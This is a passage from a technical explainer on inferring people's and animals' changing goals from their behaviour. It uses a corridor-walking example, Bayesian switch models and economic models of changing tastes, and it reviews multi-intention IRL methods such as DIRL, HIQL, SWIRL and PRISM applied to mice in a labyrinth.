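The first term is the probability that she was going to the station and still is. The second is the probability that she was going to the café and has switched to the station. The observer then applies Bayes' rule as before, with b′ as the prior.

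With σ = 0.1, the belief after the third step right is 0.981. Before the fourth step it drops to 0.9 × 0.981 + 0.1 × 0.019 = 0.885. She then steps left, which has a probability of 0.119 if she is going to the station and 0.881 if she is going to the café. The new belief in the station is

0.885 × 0.119 / (0.885 × 0.119 + 0.115 × 0.881) = 0.51

The table gives the belief in the station at every step.

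| Step | One fixed goal | σ = 0.1, before the step | σ = 0.1, after the step | σ = 0.1, in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, right | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 2, right | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 3, right | 0.998 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 4, left | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| 5, left | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 6, left | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The last column shows where the observer, having seen all six steps, thinks she was heading at each one. At the fourth step, the observer can't yet tell whether she has slipped or changed her mind. The next two steps, also to the left, make it likely that she had already changed her mind by then. An observer who assumes one fixed goal has to give the same probability for every step in hindsight, which here is 0.50.

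When there are more than two goals, *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) divides σ equally among the goals the person isn't currently pursuing.

Allowing for switches also limits how much old evidence can count. With σ = 0.1, b′ can't exceed 0.9, however far she has walked towards the station. Her first step to the left therefore lowers the belief to 0.55 or less, and a second lowers it to 0.14 or less.

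Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derive the same update for someone judging which of two sources is producing a series of noisy signals. In their account, a low σ lets the observer combine many weak signals but makes a change slow to detect, and a high σ does the opposite. At σ = 0.5, only the latest signal counts. This trade-off is most severe when each signal is weak, as it would be if the woman walked erratically.

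In one experiment, people saw a star appear on a screen and judged which of two triangles had produced it. The chance that the source would change before the next star ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 across blocks of trials, and nobody told the participants what it was. The rates implied by their choices rose with the true rates (a correlation of 0.72) but did not match them exactly. So people can learn roughly how often to expect a change, at least when they see many changes.

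### Three misreadings of the same walk

An observer who assumes the woman wanted the same thing throughout can still fit her six steps better by changing another part of the model.

The observer could treat her change of mind as noise. Whichever destination the observer considers, she took three steps towards it and three away. If p is the chance of a step towards the goal, the probability of this is p³(1 − p)³, which is highest at p = 0.5, where β = 0. The observer concludes that she walks at random, although every step she took was towards the goal she had at the time. A helper who believes this will learn nothing about her goal from her next steps.

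A low estimate of β can instead serve as a warning. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot arm to keep a cup close to the table, when none of the objectives the robot considers involves distance from the table. The method estimates β together with the person's objective. If β is low for every objective the robot considers, it infers that the right one may be missing.

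In the corridor, a low β would suggest that something was wrong with the model, but not whether the woman had switched goals, wanted something else altogether or was erratic. β may also stay high when the model is wrong because, as Bobu and colleagues acknowledge, a wrong objective can explain a person's behaviour well enough for the robot to mistake the misfit for slight noise. For example, if the woman has taken ten steps right and only just turned round, the best estimate of β, assuming she is going to the station, is still about 1.15.

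The observer could also keep β = 1 and conclude that she doesn't care where she goes. Actually, a step right was worth 2 more to her than a step left for the first half of the walk, and 2 less for the second half. If the observer fits a single value for this difference to the whole walk, the best estimate is 0, so two strong preferences look like indifference. Indifference predicts the same steps as β = 0, because behaviour depends only on β times the reward. But a helper might offer a lift to someone who has trouble getting where she wants to go, and not to someone who doesn't care where she goes.

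The observer could also group her steps by position and infer a third goal she never had. She stepped right from the middle square, and left from the square three to its right. On each of the two squares between them, she stepped once in each direction. Someone who likes those two squares, perhaps because there is a bench there, might move the same way. Suppose such a person steps towards them from either side with probability 0.88, and is equally likely to step either way while on them. Cao and colleagues' theorem guarantees that some fixed reward function produces this policy.

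| Explanation | Probability of the six steps | Chance that the next step is left | What a helper might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal, β = 1 | 0.0012 | 0.50 | Toss a coin between station and café |
| One goal, β = 0 | 0.016 | 0.50 | Ignore her steps and ask |
| No preference, β = 1 | 0.016 | 0.50 | Leave her alone |
| Likes the middle stretch | 0.048 | 0.12 | Offer her a seat there |
| Goal switch, σ = 0.1, β = 1 | 0.021 | 0.78 | Meet her at the café |

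The invented liking for the middle stretch makes the six steps more than twice as probable as the true explanation, a goal switch, does. But the observer chose that liking after seeing the steps, and a sensible prior would count against it. If the next step went left, the goal switch would become about three times as probable as the liking for the middle, but an observer whose record stops after six steps wouldn't see that step.

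A longer record would also help rule out random walking. If she took ten steps each way in a longer corridor, her walk would be over 800 times as probable under a goal switch as under random steps. With three steps each way, it is only 1.4 times as probable.

Animals' movements can cause the same confusion. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) studied records of ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. The mice could drink at only one location, and at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that has just drunk may go home from a junction where it would have turned towards the water a few minutes earlier. Sheng and colleagues point out that standard IRL would merge these goals into one reward function. They are among several groups developing methods to recover the separate goals.

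### Mistaking a slip for a switch

An observer who expects too many switches makes the opposite mistake. Suppose another woman is heading to the station the whole time. She takes three steps right, one step left by mistake, and then carries on to the right. The table shows how strongly the observer believes she is going to the station, for four values of σ.

| Step | σ = 0 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
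|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, right | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 4, left by mistake | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 5, right | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

With σ = 0.3, a friend driving to meet her would turn towards the café after her slip, then turn back one step later. With σ = 0, the friend would rightly keep going, but would take too long to turn if she really had changed her mind.

Suppose the observer is certain that she was going to the station before she stepped left. The probability that she kept her goal and slipped is (1 − σ) × 0.12, and the probability that she switched and stepped towards the café is σ × 0.88. These are equal when σ = 0.12, the same as the chance of a slip. A single step back is more likely to be a slip if σ is below that value, and a switch if σ is above it. The observer can't simply choose whichever σ fits each walk best, because enough switches can explain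 any walk.

The right σ may also change during the walk. People in the fishing game became less willing to abandon a net as it filled, which suggests that a step back near the station is more likely to be a slip than the same step in the middle of the corridor. An observer who uses one σ throughout can't account for this difference.

Even a correct σ doesn't help much with mistakes that last for several steps. The Boltzmann formula treats each slip as independent, so three in a row have a probability of 0.12³, or about 0.0017. But a woman talking on her phone might take three steps towards her office out of habit. If the café is in the same direction, an observer with σ = 0.1 will be 97% sure that she has decided to go to the café.

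*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) notes that most Bayesian models of how people infer others' goals treat mistakes only as Boltzmann noise in actions, and that researchers have paid little attention to mistaken plans. It adds that even 18-month-old infants seem to allow for other people's errors when they infer goals, and so can offer help.

### How people interpret a change of direction

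Baker and colleagues tested which assumptions about goals best match the judgements of human observers. Participants watched animations of "aliens" moving through simple mazes, and the researchers compared their ratings with four models:

- **One goal (M1):** the alien pursues a single goal until it gets there, so any detour is noise.
- **Changing goals (M2):** the alien may switch goals after any action, with probability σ.
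- **Subgoals (M3):** the alien may have to pass through another place on the way to its final goal.
- **Latest movement (H):** the alien's goal is probably whatever it has just moved towards.

In the latest-movement model, an extreme case of the changing-goals model, the alien picks a goal at random after every action, so its earlier movements carry no information about its current goal.

In the first experiment, 16 participants saw 99 animations with three possible goals, marked A, B and C. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 people saw 95 animations with longer paths and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. The third experiment, with 23 participants, tested whether people would infer a subgoal and use it to predict a new path. The table gives the correlation between each model and the participants'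 average ratings.

| Model | Goal now | Goal at an earlier point | Predicted new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The one-goal model was wrong in the same way as the observer who attributes behaviour to noise. It best matched the first experiment's ratings with β = 0.5, while the changing-goals model did so with β = 2. With only one goal available, the model could fit the aliens' detours only with a lower β, which treats their actions as less reliable.

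The subgoal model did well in the first experiment because it could treat a turn as a sign that the alien had reached a subgoal and was now heading for its final goal. It failed in the second because its final goal had to be the same at every point on a path, whereas participants named different goals at different points, as the changing-goals model allows.

The changing-goals and latest-movement models made similar predictions for most animations, but they differed on a set of mazes with a gap in a wall. In some of these, the alien went round the wall instead of through the gap, and its next few moves fitted goals A and B equally well. Participants still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien going to B would have saved time by using the gap. The latest-movement model did not take the earlier detour into account, so it gave the two goals almost equal probability.

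When the alien then took one clear step towards B, participants quickly changed their minds, but the one-goal model still rated A more likely. Only the changing-goals model matched people both before and after that step, because it used the detour as evidence while the alien's movement was ambiguous and gave it less weight once the alien turned. Its overall lead in the first experiment, 0.97 to 0.96, comes mainly from this small set of animations.

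People seemed to use a different σ in each experiment. In Baker and colleagues' changing-goals model, the alien sometimes picks a goal at random from all three, and may pick the one it already has. The model best matched people's judgements in the first experiment when the alien picked again after 25% of actions, which makes σ about 0.17. In the second experiment the figure was 65%, which makes σ about 0.43. Asking participants in the second experiment about an earlier goal may have suggested that the goal had changed. The researchers had also told them that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go, which may have made them expect more erratic behaviour.

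In the third experiment, participants saw up to four paths taken by the same alien to the same destination, then judged whether it would take a direct or an indirect route from a new starting point. They expected the indirect route when the alien had made large detours through the same square from different starting points. The changing-goals model could explain each detour as a change of mind, but it did not predict that the alien would change its mind at the same place next time. Similarly, if someone always stops at one shop on the way home, an observer can predict their route better by treating the shop as part of the plan.

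Baker and colleagues also calculated how well each model explained the aliens' paths, without using the participants' ratings. The changing-goals model did best on the paths in the first two experiments, and the subgoal model did best on those in the third. The same models also best matched people's judgements, so participants may have chosen the kind of explanation that suited the paths they saw.

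These results don't show that participants were right about the aliens. The researchers had made the paths in the first two experiments by choosing a destination and a route. The alien that went round the wall and then turned to B was following a path drawn to B from the start, yet the changing-goals model inferred that it had changed its goal. The alien had no goals of its own, so the correlation of 0.97 shows only that the model's inferences were similar to the participants'.

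Testing how accurately people infer goals requires agents whose goals the experimenter knows. IGERT's *Intentions in virtual environments*, a report from a research training programme at Rutgers University, describes a virtual world in which agents moved around, ate, and started or avoided fights. People watching the agents identified their hidden mental states correctly 52% of the time, twice the chance rate.

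## Why unlimited goal changes can explain any behaviour

An observer can better understand a woman who turns round in the corridor by allowing that her goal may have changed. But if the observer lets her goal change at every step, they can explain anything she does. If she steps right, she wanted to go to the station at that moment, and if she steps left, she wanted to go to the café. This account fits all 64 possible sequences of six left or right steps equally well, even if we assume that she never makes a mistake.

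The same is true of any record of behaviour. Let a₁, a₂, … be the actions that the person took, and let the reward at step t be

R_t(s, a) = 1 if a = a_t, and 0 otherwise

The person then collects a reward of 1 at every step. No other plan could have collected more, so their behaviour was optimal, whether or not they foresaw the changes in their rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any reward function fits the behaviour if the planner is free to vary. Here the planner is perfectly rational, and the rewards vary instead.

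An account that fits every record of behaviour does not help predict what someone will do next. If the woman is equally likely to want either destination at each step, whatever she wanted before, the chance that her next step is to the right is always 0.5, the same as for someone walking at random.

A fixed goal rules out some behaviour. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) point out that someone whose intentions stay the same has no incentive to act differently when they return to the same place. If the woman steps right from one square and later steps left from it, an observer who assumes a fixed goal has to call one of those steps a mistake.

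### Changing tastes in economics

Economists run into the same problem when they let tastes change freely. Suppose a café customer makes these purchases in two successive weeks:

| Week | Price of tea | Price of cake | Purchases | Cost | Cost of the other week's purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | 1 tea, 2 cakes | £5 | £4 |
| 2 | £2 | £1 | 2 teas, 1 cake | £5 | £4 |

Each week, the customer could have bought the other week's basket and had £1 left over. If their tastes were fixed, they would have to prefer each basket to the other, which is the kind of cycle that Afriat's theorem rules out.

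Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, allow for changing tastes by adding a term to a fixed utility function v:

u_t(q) = v(q) + α_t · q

Here q lists the quantities bought, and α_t raises or lowers the value of one more unit of each good in period t. If every α_t is free to vary, then whatever the customer buys, some set of α_t values explains it. Adams and colleagues prove that this holds even if only the taste for a single good changes, as long as the customer buys a different amount of that good in every period.

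This works because a stronger taste for tea has the same effect as a discount on it. If a cup is worth £1.50 more to the customer in week 2 than their fixed tastes imply, they behave as if their tastes were unchanged and tea cost only 50p. At that price, their two teas and one cake cost £2, and the basket from week 1 costs £2.50. Choosing the cheaper basket no longer shows that they prefer it, so the contradiction disappears. Any increase of more than £1 a cup would also remove the contradiction.

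For a longer record, the observer can suppose that the customer's taste for tea fell by different amounts, so that they always behaved as if tea were extremely expensive. Of any two baskets, the one with more tea then counts as more expensive. The observer can infer from a purchase only that the customer prefers that basket to others with less tea, so these preferences can never form a cycle.

### The smallest change that fits

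Since some change of taste always fits, Adams and colleagues look for the smallest one. They minimise the sum of the squared α_t while requiring the resulting tastes to explain every purchase. They used this method to study how much of the fall in British smoking between 1980 and 2000 came from rising tobacco prices and how much from changing tastes.

Prices alone could not explain the behaviour of any group in the study. Among light and moderate smokers, tastes moved further away from tobacco for people who had stayed at school beyond the minimum age than for those who hadn't. Among heavy smokers, this difference wasn't statistically significant. The survey covered different households each year, so these results depend on the assumption that changing tastes didn't alter who smoked more than whom within each education group.

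The smallest change in goals that fits a person's behaviour is only a lower bound on how much their goals changed. If a customer came to like tea more in the same week that it became cheaper, they would buy more of it. Someone with fixed tastes might do the same, so the smallest change that fits could be zero even though the customer's tastes had changed.

In *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media*, Aprem and Krishnamurthy (2016) instead allow only one change, at an unknown time, and test whether any date for it fits the record. One change is enough to explain the two weeks in the café. But if the prices and purchases of week 1 came back in week 3, one change would not be enough, because wherever it fell, two neighbouring weeks would still have the same tastes and contradictory purchases. They restricted the kind of change partly so that some records would fail the test.

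Suppose a diner chooses one dish from every possible menu made from N dishes, and may use a different ranking for each menu. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) show in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* that N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain the choices. Let b be a dish that the diner doesn't order from the full menu, and give every other dish its own ranking, with that dish first and b second. If the diner orders one of those other dishes, its own ranking explains the choice. If they order b, the menu isn't the full one, so some dish x is missing, and the ranking that puts x first and b second explains the choice.

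As the number of options, N, grows, the proportion of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks to zero. So we learn something about a diner if two rankings explain their choices among 20 dishes, but nothing if it takes 19. The smallest number of rankings that fits someone's choices can still be misleading. A person who always orders the second-cheapest wine from lists drawn from the same eight wines needs three rankings, but may have one simple reason, such as believing that the cheapest wine on any list is undrinkable.

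### Restrictions on when and how goals change

An observer of the woman in the corridor also needs to limit the goal changes they attribute to her. They could assume that she switches goals as few times as the record allows. This assumption suits someone running a single errand, but a parent cooking while looking after a toddler may switch every minute. The observer would then look for a single goal, like the invented liking for the middle of the corridor, to explain behaviour that really had several.

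A *persistence prior* makes each goal switch improbable without limiting the number of switches. The constant switch probability σ is one example. Šošić and colleagues use another, which makes two decisions more likely to share a goal if they happened close together in time. They developed it because an earlier method did not use the order of events, which made it hard to tell a slip from a real change of intention. A persistence prior assumes that people stay with a goal for a while, so it can mislead the observer when a real goal is brief. If the woman takes one step back to post a letter and then carries on, the observer will probably call it a slip.

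The observer can also assume that people keep returning to a small number of goals. Sheng and colleagues used three for the mice in their labyrinth, which turned out to be finding water, going home and exploring. They chose three partly because the task had two obvious goals, and because adding more than three improved predictions little. If a mouse once went to investigate a noise, the observer would have to classify that as exploring, looking for water or going home.

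Another possibility is that people always care about the same few things, or *features*, and only the weight they give each one changes. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) describes *dynamic IRL*, a method that lets these weights change smoothly, because tiredness, fullness and curiosity can gradually alter an animal's goals. These assumptions could mislead an observer when someone suddenly remembers an appointment or starts to care about something new.

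Even with a short list of goals or features, the observer has to limit how often or how quickly the goals or feature weights change. In the corridor, two goals are enough to explain every sequence of steps if they can alternate freely, and so are two features if their weights can change freely.

Switches can also depend on events the observer sees. A *reward machine* is a set of goals with rules for moving between them, such as "after reaching room A, go to room B". Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, infer these rules when the observer can see which room someone is in but not their current goal. If the person acts differently in the same place after two different histories, the machine must be in a different state after each. A computer then searches for the smallest machine that fits these differences. If the observer knows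 the person's policy after every history up to a sufficient length, this machine produces the same behaviour as the true one, though its rewards may differ.

This method requires the observer to know in advance which events might matter. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) extends it to observers who don't. Both versions assume that the same events always lead to the same goal, which would be wrong for someone who gives up unpredictably. In one of Sheng and colleagues' simulations, an agent abandons its goal with a probability of 0.15 after one collision with a barrier, 0.30 after two, and so on up to 0.9. An observer can also record the wrong events. If the woman turns back because of a text message that arrives just as a bus passes, an observer who records only buses may conclude that passing buses make her go to the café.

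### Finding the reward function with the fewest switches

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study the first of these restrictions mathematically. They consider a task with a fixed number of steps, in which both the policy π_t and the reward function r_t can change from one step to the next. Cao and colleagues' formula then becomes

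r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γ E[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

for any numbers ν_t(s), with ν equal to zero after the last step. So even when the observer knows the probability of every action at every step, some changing reward function fits, and usually infinitely many do.

Their algorithm finds one with as few switches as possible. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the longest final stretch that a single reward function can explain. Checking a stretch only requires solving a set of linear equations. The algorithm then places a switch at the start of that stretch and repeats the process on the earlier steps.

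The algorithm can safely go as far back as possible each time, because a reward function that fits a stretch of steps also fits any shorter stretch within it. What the person expects to gain after the stretch doesn't affect whether a single function can fit it, because potential shaping can make up for any difference. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay prove that the algorithm always finds the smallest number of switches in polynomial time.

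They tested the method on a five-by-five grid with 50 steps and five switches at random times. Given the exact policy, it found all five. When it had to estimate the policy from recorded trajectories, it found 1.1 switches on average from 200,000 trajectories, 3.0 from 800,000 and all five from 8 million. The method adds a switch only when no single reward function fits within the margin of error, and less data widens that margin, so it finds fewer switches.

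Eight million trajectories is far more than anyone could record of one person, and the rewards also have to change at the same steps in every trajectory. This timing might fit animals with regular feeding times, but not a woman who changes her mind at a different place each Saturday.

The model also assumes that the person knows in advance how their rewards will change. If a switch comes as a surprise, the method can still find when it happened, but it may add a shaping term to the reward function for the earlier goal.

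In the same paper, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay test the assumption of shared features. The smallest number of features is hard to find exactly, so they minimise a related quantity that is easier to compute. In their experiment, an agent cared about a home square and a water square, and the weight it gave each drifted over time. They inferred its rewards in an open grid, then used those rewards to predict its behaviour in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with squares that were hard to leave. In both, their predictions were better than those of dynamic IRL and of a method that assumed fixed rewards, and close to those made with the true rewards.

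### Why rewards can't be compared across goals

Even if the observer knows which goal the woman had at each step, they may be unable to tell which goal was better for her.

Suppose something outside her rewards causes the switch, so that nothing she does affects when it happens. While she pursues a goal, she acts as if it will last. Adding the same constant to every reward for that goal then leaves her behaviour unchanged, as it would with a single fixed goal, as long as she can't affect how long the episode lasts. The constant can differ from goal to goal.

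The same is true if she foresees the switches. Let c_t be the constant for the goal she has at step t, and add

k_t = c_t + γc_{t+1} + γ²c_{t+2} + …

to ν_t(s) for every state s, stopping the sum at the last step. Since k_t − γk_{t+1} = c_t, the formula for r_t gives the original reward plus c_t, with the same policy. The rewards also change at the same steps as before, so looking for the fewest switches doesn't remove the ambiguity.

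For example, suppose the woman takes exactly six steps in the corridor, and gets a reward of 1 for each step towards her current goal and −1 for each step away. She takes three steps towards the station and then three towards the café.

| Reward functions | Total while pursuing the station | Total while pursuing the café | Better goal for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 3 | Neither |
| 10 more per step under the station goal | 33 | 3 | Station |
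| 10 more per step under the café goal | 3 | 33 | Café |

All three rows predict the same steps with the same probabilities. The observer can tell that she wanted to get closer to the station and then to the café, but not whether the change made her better or worse off. If β might also differ between the two goals, the observer can't tell which one she cared about more.

Sheng and colleagues' method has the same ambiguity, because it computes the policy for each goal separately and doesn't use the rewards to predict when a mouse switches goals. The rewards it infers for water and home therefore can't show whether a mouse was better off going for a drink or home.

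Economists can't tell from purchases whether someone was better off with their earlier tastes or their later ones, because adding a different constant to the person's utility in each period would leave every purchase the same. Adams and colleagues note that a smoker whose tastes have changed enough might have to be paid to smoke as much as they once did, but that only compares two amounts of smoking under the later tastes.

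The observer could choose the constants by convention. Kang describes normalisations that econometricians and machine-learning researchers use to select one reward function from the many that fit. But setting the average reward under each goal to zero, for instance, would assume that the two goals are equally good on average.

### When the person chose to switch

A switch is evidence about which goal is better if the woman made it for that reason. Suppose that at some square she compares the value of continuing to the station, V_S, with the value of going to the café, V_C, and that changing plans has a mental cost k. If she makes this choice in a Boltzmann-rational way, then

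log(P(switch) / P(stay)) = β(V_C − V_S − k)

Adding a constant to the rewards for the café alone would now make her switch more often, so the observer can no longer choose the two constants independently. But a higher switching cost would cancel out the effect of a more valuable café, so the observer has to know or estimate k.

Seeing her switch in both directions can help. Suppose β = 1 and that, at this square, she abandons the station for the café 10% of the time and abandons the café for the station 2% of the time. If the cost is the same both ways, then

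V_C − V_S − k = log(0.10/0.90) = −2.2

V_S − V_C − k = log(0.02/0.98) = −3.9

Adding the equations gives k = 3.0, and subtracting them gives V_C − V_S = 0.8. So the café is worth slightly more to her, though she usually continues to the station once she has set off for it. An observer who saw only her walks to the station and assumed that switching was free would conclude that the station was worth 2.2 more than the café.

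This calculation assumes that she considers both goals at every step. Bratman's account of intention suggests that people usually don't, so her failure to switch may show only that she didn't reconsider. The calculation also assumes that she compares the goals the same way whichever one she is pursuing. If she switches to the café when she is hungry and to the station when she is full, each switch shows only which goal she ranked higher at that moment.

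## Recovering a sequence of goals from recorded behaviour

If an observer knew which goal the woman in the corridor had at every step, they could sort her steps by goal and apply ordinary IRL to each group. They could also work out when she switched goals if they knew the reward function for each one, as in the example of the station and the café. A researcher watching a mouse in a maze usually doesn't know the mouse's goal at each step or the reward function for each goal.

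Many methods let each record switch goals at its own times, unlike the algorithm for finding the fewest switches in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. These methods use *expectation-maximisation*, a general procedure for fitting models with hidden variables. It starts from a guess and alternates between estimating the goals and estimating the rewards.

### Expectation-maximisation, step by step

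Suppose the woman takes three steps right and then three steps left. The observer assumes she had two goals, A and B, and a switch probability σ of 0.1, but doesn't know what either goal was. For each goal, the observer has to estimate how much more a step right is worth to her than a step left.

The observer must start with a guess in which the goals differ. For example, a step right might be worth 1.1 more than a step left under goal A, and 1.1 less under goal B. With β = 1, the person then steps right with probability 0.75 under A and 0.25 under B.

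**Assign.** The observer calculates the probability that she had each goal k at each step t. This is the goal's *responsibility* for the action:

w_{t,k} = c_{t,k} π_k(a_t | s_t) / Σ_j c_{t,j} π_j(a_t | s_t)

Here π_k(a_t | s_t) is the probability that someone with goal k would take the action she took, and the sum is over all the goals. The term c_{t,k} is the probability of goal k at that step, judged from everything except the action itself. At the fourth step, the other five steps give goal A a probability of 0.56. She then steps left, so A's responsibility is

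0.56 × 0.25 / (0.56 × 0.25 + 0.44 × 0.75) = 0.30

Over the six steps, A's responsibilities are 0.84, 0.82, 0.70, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.16.

**Refit.** The observer now chooses the reward function for each goal that maximises

Σ_t w_{t,k} log π_k(a_t | s_t)

This is ordinary IRL, except that each step is weighted by its responsibility. For goal A, the rightward steps have a total weight of 2.35 out of 3, so the estimated probability of a rightward step rises from 0.75 to 0.78. The observer can also re-estimate σ, but here it stays at 0.1.

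The observer then repeats the process, and the next round raises the probability to 0.83. Each new estimate fits the record at least as well as the one before, and the observer stops when the improvement becomes negligible. In this example the estimate keeps rising towards 1, because nothing in the six steps suggests that she ever slips. A longer record with some slips would give a more realistic value.

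The answer can depend on the first guess. If the observer starts with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first round lowers the 0.6 slightly, and later rounds take both goals to 0.5. The observer ends up with two identical goals that express no preference, although a better explanation exists. With ten steps each way instead of three, the same guess would lead to two opposite goals. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, ran their algorithm from 20 random starting points and kept the best result.

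This method works only if the observer uses the order of the steps. An observer who ignored the order would set c to 0.5 for both goals at every step. Goal A's responsibility for each step right would then equal the observer's guessed probability, and refitting would return the same value, so the observer would learn nothing.

### From whole records to single steps

Early methods inferred different goals for different records. In 2011, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used expectation-maximisation to group whole records and fit one reward function to each group. This could separate commuters from tourists, but it could not find the point where a commuter gave up and went for lunch. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also groups whole records, but it first groups them by how similar the behaviour looks and then learns a reward function for each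 group.

Michini and How's Bayesian nonparametric IRL (BNIRL), from 2012, assigns each action to a subgoal, usually a single place that the person wants to reach. As Šošić and colleagues explain, the analyst doesn't fix the number of subgoals. The prior probability that an action belongs to an existing subgoal is proportional to the number of other actions already assigned to that subgoal, and the prior probability that it belongs to a new one is proportional to a constant α. If six other actions are assigned to the station and three to the café, and α = 1, the prior probabilities are 0.6 for the station, 0.3 for the café and 0.1 for somewhere new.

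BNIRL ignores the order of actions, so a subgoal from an hour ago counts as much as one from the previous step. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* notes that models of this kind often create redundant goals and switch rapidly among them.

In Nguyen and colleagues' model, the order of goals matters because the chance of switching depends on the person's current goal and location, and can also depend on conditions there. Their motivating example is a driver who is taking the motorway to lunch and changes route when an electronic toll comes into effect. In one simulation, agents sometimes turned back at barriers. The researchers removed every record that passed through one of the barrier squares, and the method still accurately predicted the chance of switching there because it had learned the effect of barriers from other squares.

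Later methods disagree about whether goals change gradually or suddenly. Dynamic IRL (DIRL), the method with smoothly changing weights that Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) introduced in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, represents the reward at time t as a weighted sum of maps:

r_t(s) = Σ_k α_{k,t} u_k(s)

Each map u_k assigns a reward to every location, and α_{k,t} is the map's weight at time t. A mouse can therefore be partly going for water and partly going home. DIRL uses the same weights for every record at a given time, so it describes how a typical visit to the maze unfolds, not when an individual mouse changes its goal.

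Hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), the method in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning*, represents behaviour as the pursuit of one goal at a time, with sudden switches between goals. The switching is *memoryless*, meaning that the chance of each next goal depends only on the current one. In this model, a mouse that has been searching for water for ten minutes is exactly as likely to give up as one that has just begun.

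HIQL predicted the movements of mice better than DIRL did, and its developers conclude that sudden switches describe animals' intentions better than gradual change does. But in their simulation HIQL predicted better even when both methods had only one goal, so part of its advantage comes from how it fits rewards. Gradual models are still used. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) applies one to mice in a maze and mice moving freely.

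*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SWIRL, a method that keeps sudden switches between goals but adds some memory. The chance of switching depends on where the animal is, and the reward can depend on where it has just been. This suits the thirsty mice in the labyrinth, which had to wait between drinks at the water port. Under one of the goals SWIRL recovered, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, a mouse gets 0.7 for reaching the port from elsewhere. Once there, it gets 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying.

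### What the methods found in mice

Researchers have applied all four recent methods, including PRISM (the recurrent network described below), to the thirsty mice in the 127-location labyrinth. They have also applied two of the methods to ten other mice, which were not short of water and had no water port.

| Method | How goals change | Goals in thirsty mice | Goals in the other mice |
|---|---|---|---|
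| DIRL | Gradually | Water, home | Explore, home |
| HIQL | Suddenly, without memory | "Thirsty", "tired" | "Exploring", "tired" |
| SWIRL | Suddenly, depending on location | Water, home, explore | Not tested |
| PRISM | Suddenly, depending on the record so far | Water, home, explore | Not tested |

The agreement about water and home is good evidence that the methods can find real goals. SWIRL was not given the locations of the water or the entrance, yet the stretches it labelled "water" usually ended at the port. The timing also makes sense. In DIRL's results for thirsty mice, the water was the most rewarding place at the start of a visit, and home became more rewarding after about six seconds.

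The evidence that thirsty mice have exploration as a separate goal is weaker. When Ashwood and colleagues added a third map to DIRL for these mice, it was a second copy of the water map. HIQL's developers chose two goals using a score that rewards accurate prediction and penalises extra parameters. Both teams studied short visits, whereas SWIRL and PRISM used stretches of 500 moves, which may include wandering that the short visits left out.

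Researchers also choose the goals' names after looking at the results. DIRL's "explore" map gives high rewards to many places and a very low reward to the entrance. A mouse with this reward function may be curious about the maze, or it may just be avoiding the entrance.

In another experiment, HIQL's developers studied mice choosing between two water spouts, only one of which worked at a time. The score they used to choose the number of goals supported either two or three, and they chose three because the results made more biological sense. They named the goals "exploitation", "exploration" and "disengaged". The mice chose correctly 86% of the time under "exploitation", and less often under the other two. But a mouse that tries the other spout probably still wants water, so these may be different ways of pursuing one goal.

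Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that the inferred rewards are accurate either. Ke and colleagues tested four versions of SWIRL on simulated animals that alternated between water and home. All four predicted new behaviour better than a model with one fixed reward function, but only the version with both kinds of memory recovered the rewards accurately.

Nobody knows a real animal's true rewards, but Ke and colleagues compared the rewards SWIRL inferred with measurements of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, in mice wandering around an empty arena. SWIRL found five hidden modes of behaviour, in which the correlation between inferred rewards and dopamine ranged from 0.04 to 0.48. The rewards in some modes may therefore reflect something in the brain, but in at least one they had almost no relation to dopamine.

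### PRISM and longer memories

SWIRL represents memory by adding past locations to the state, so the number of states quickly becomes unmanageable. Remembering two locations in the labyrinth already requires 127², or 16,129, states. Sheng and colleagues' method, PRISM, instead uses a *recurrent neural network*, which carries a summary of the record from each step to the next.

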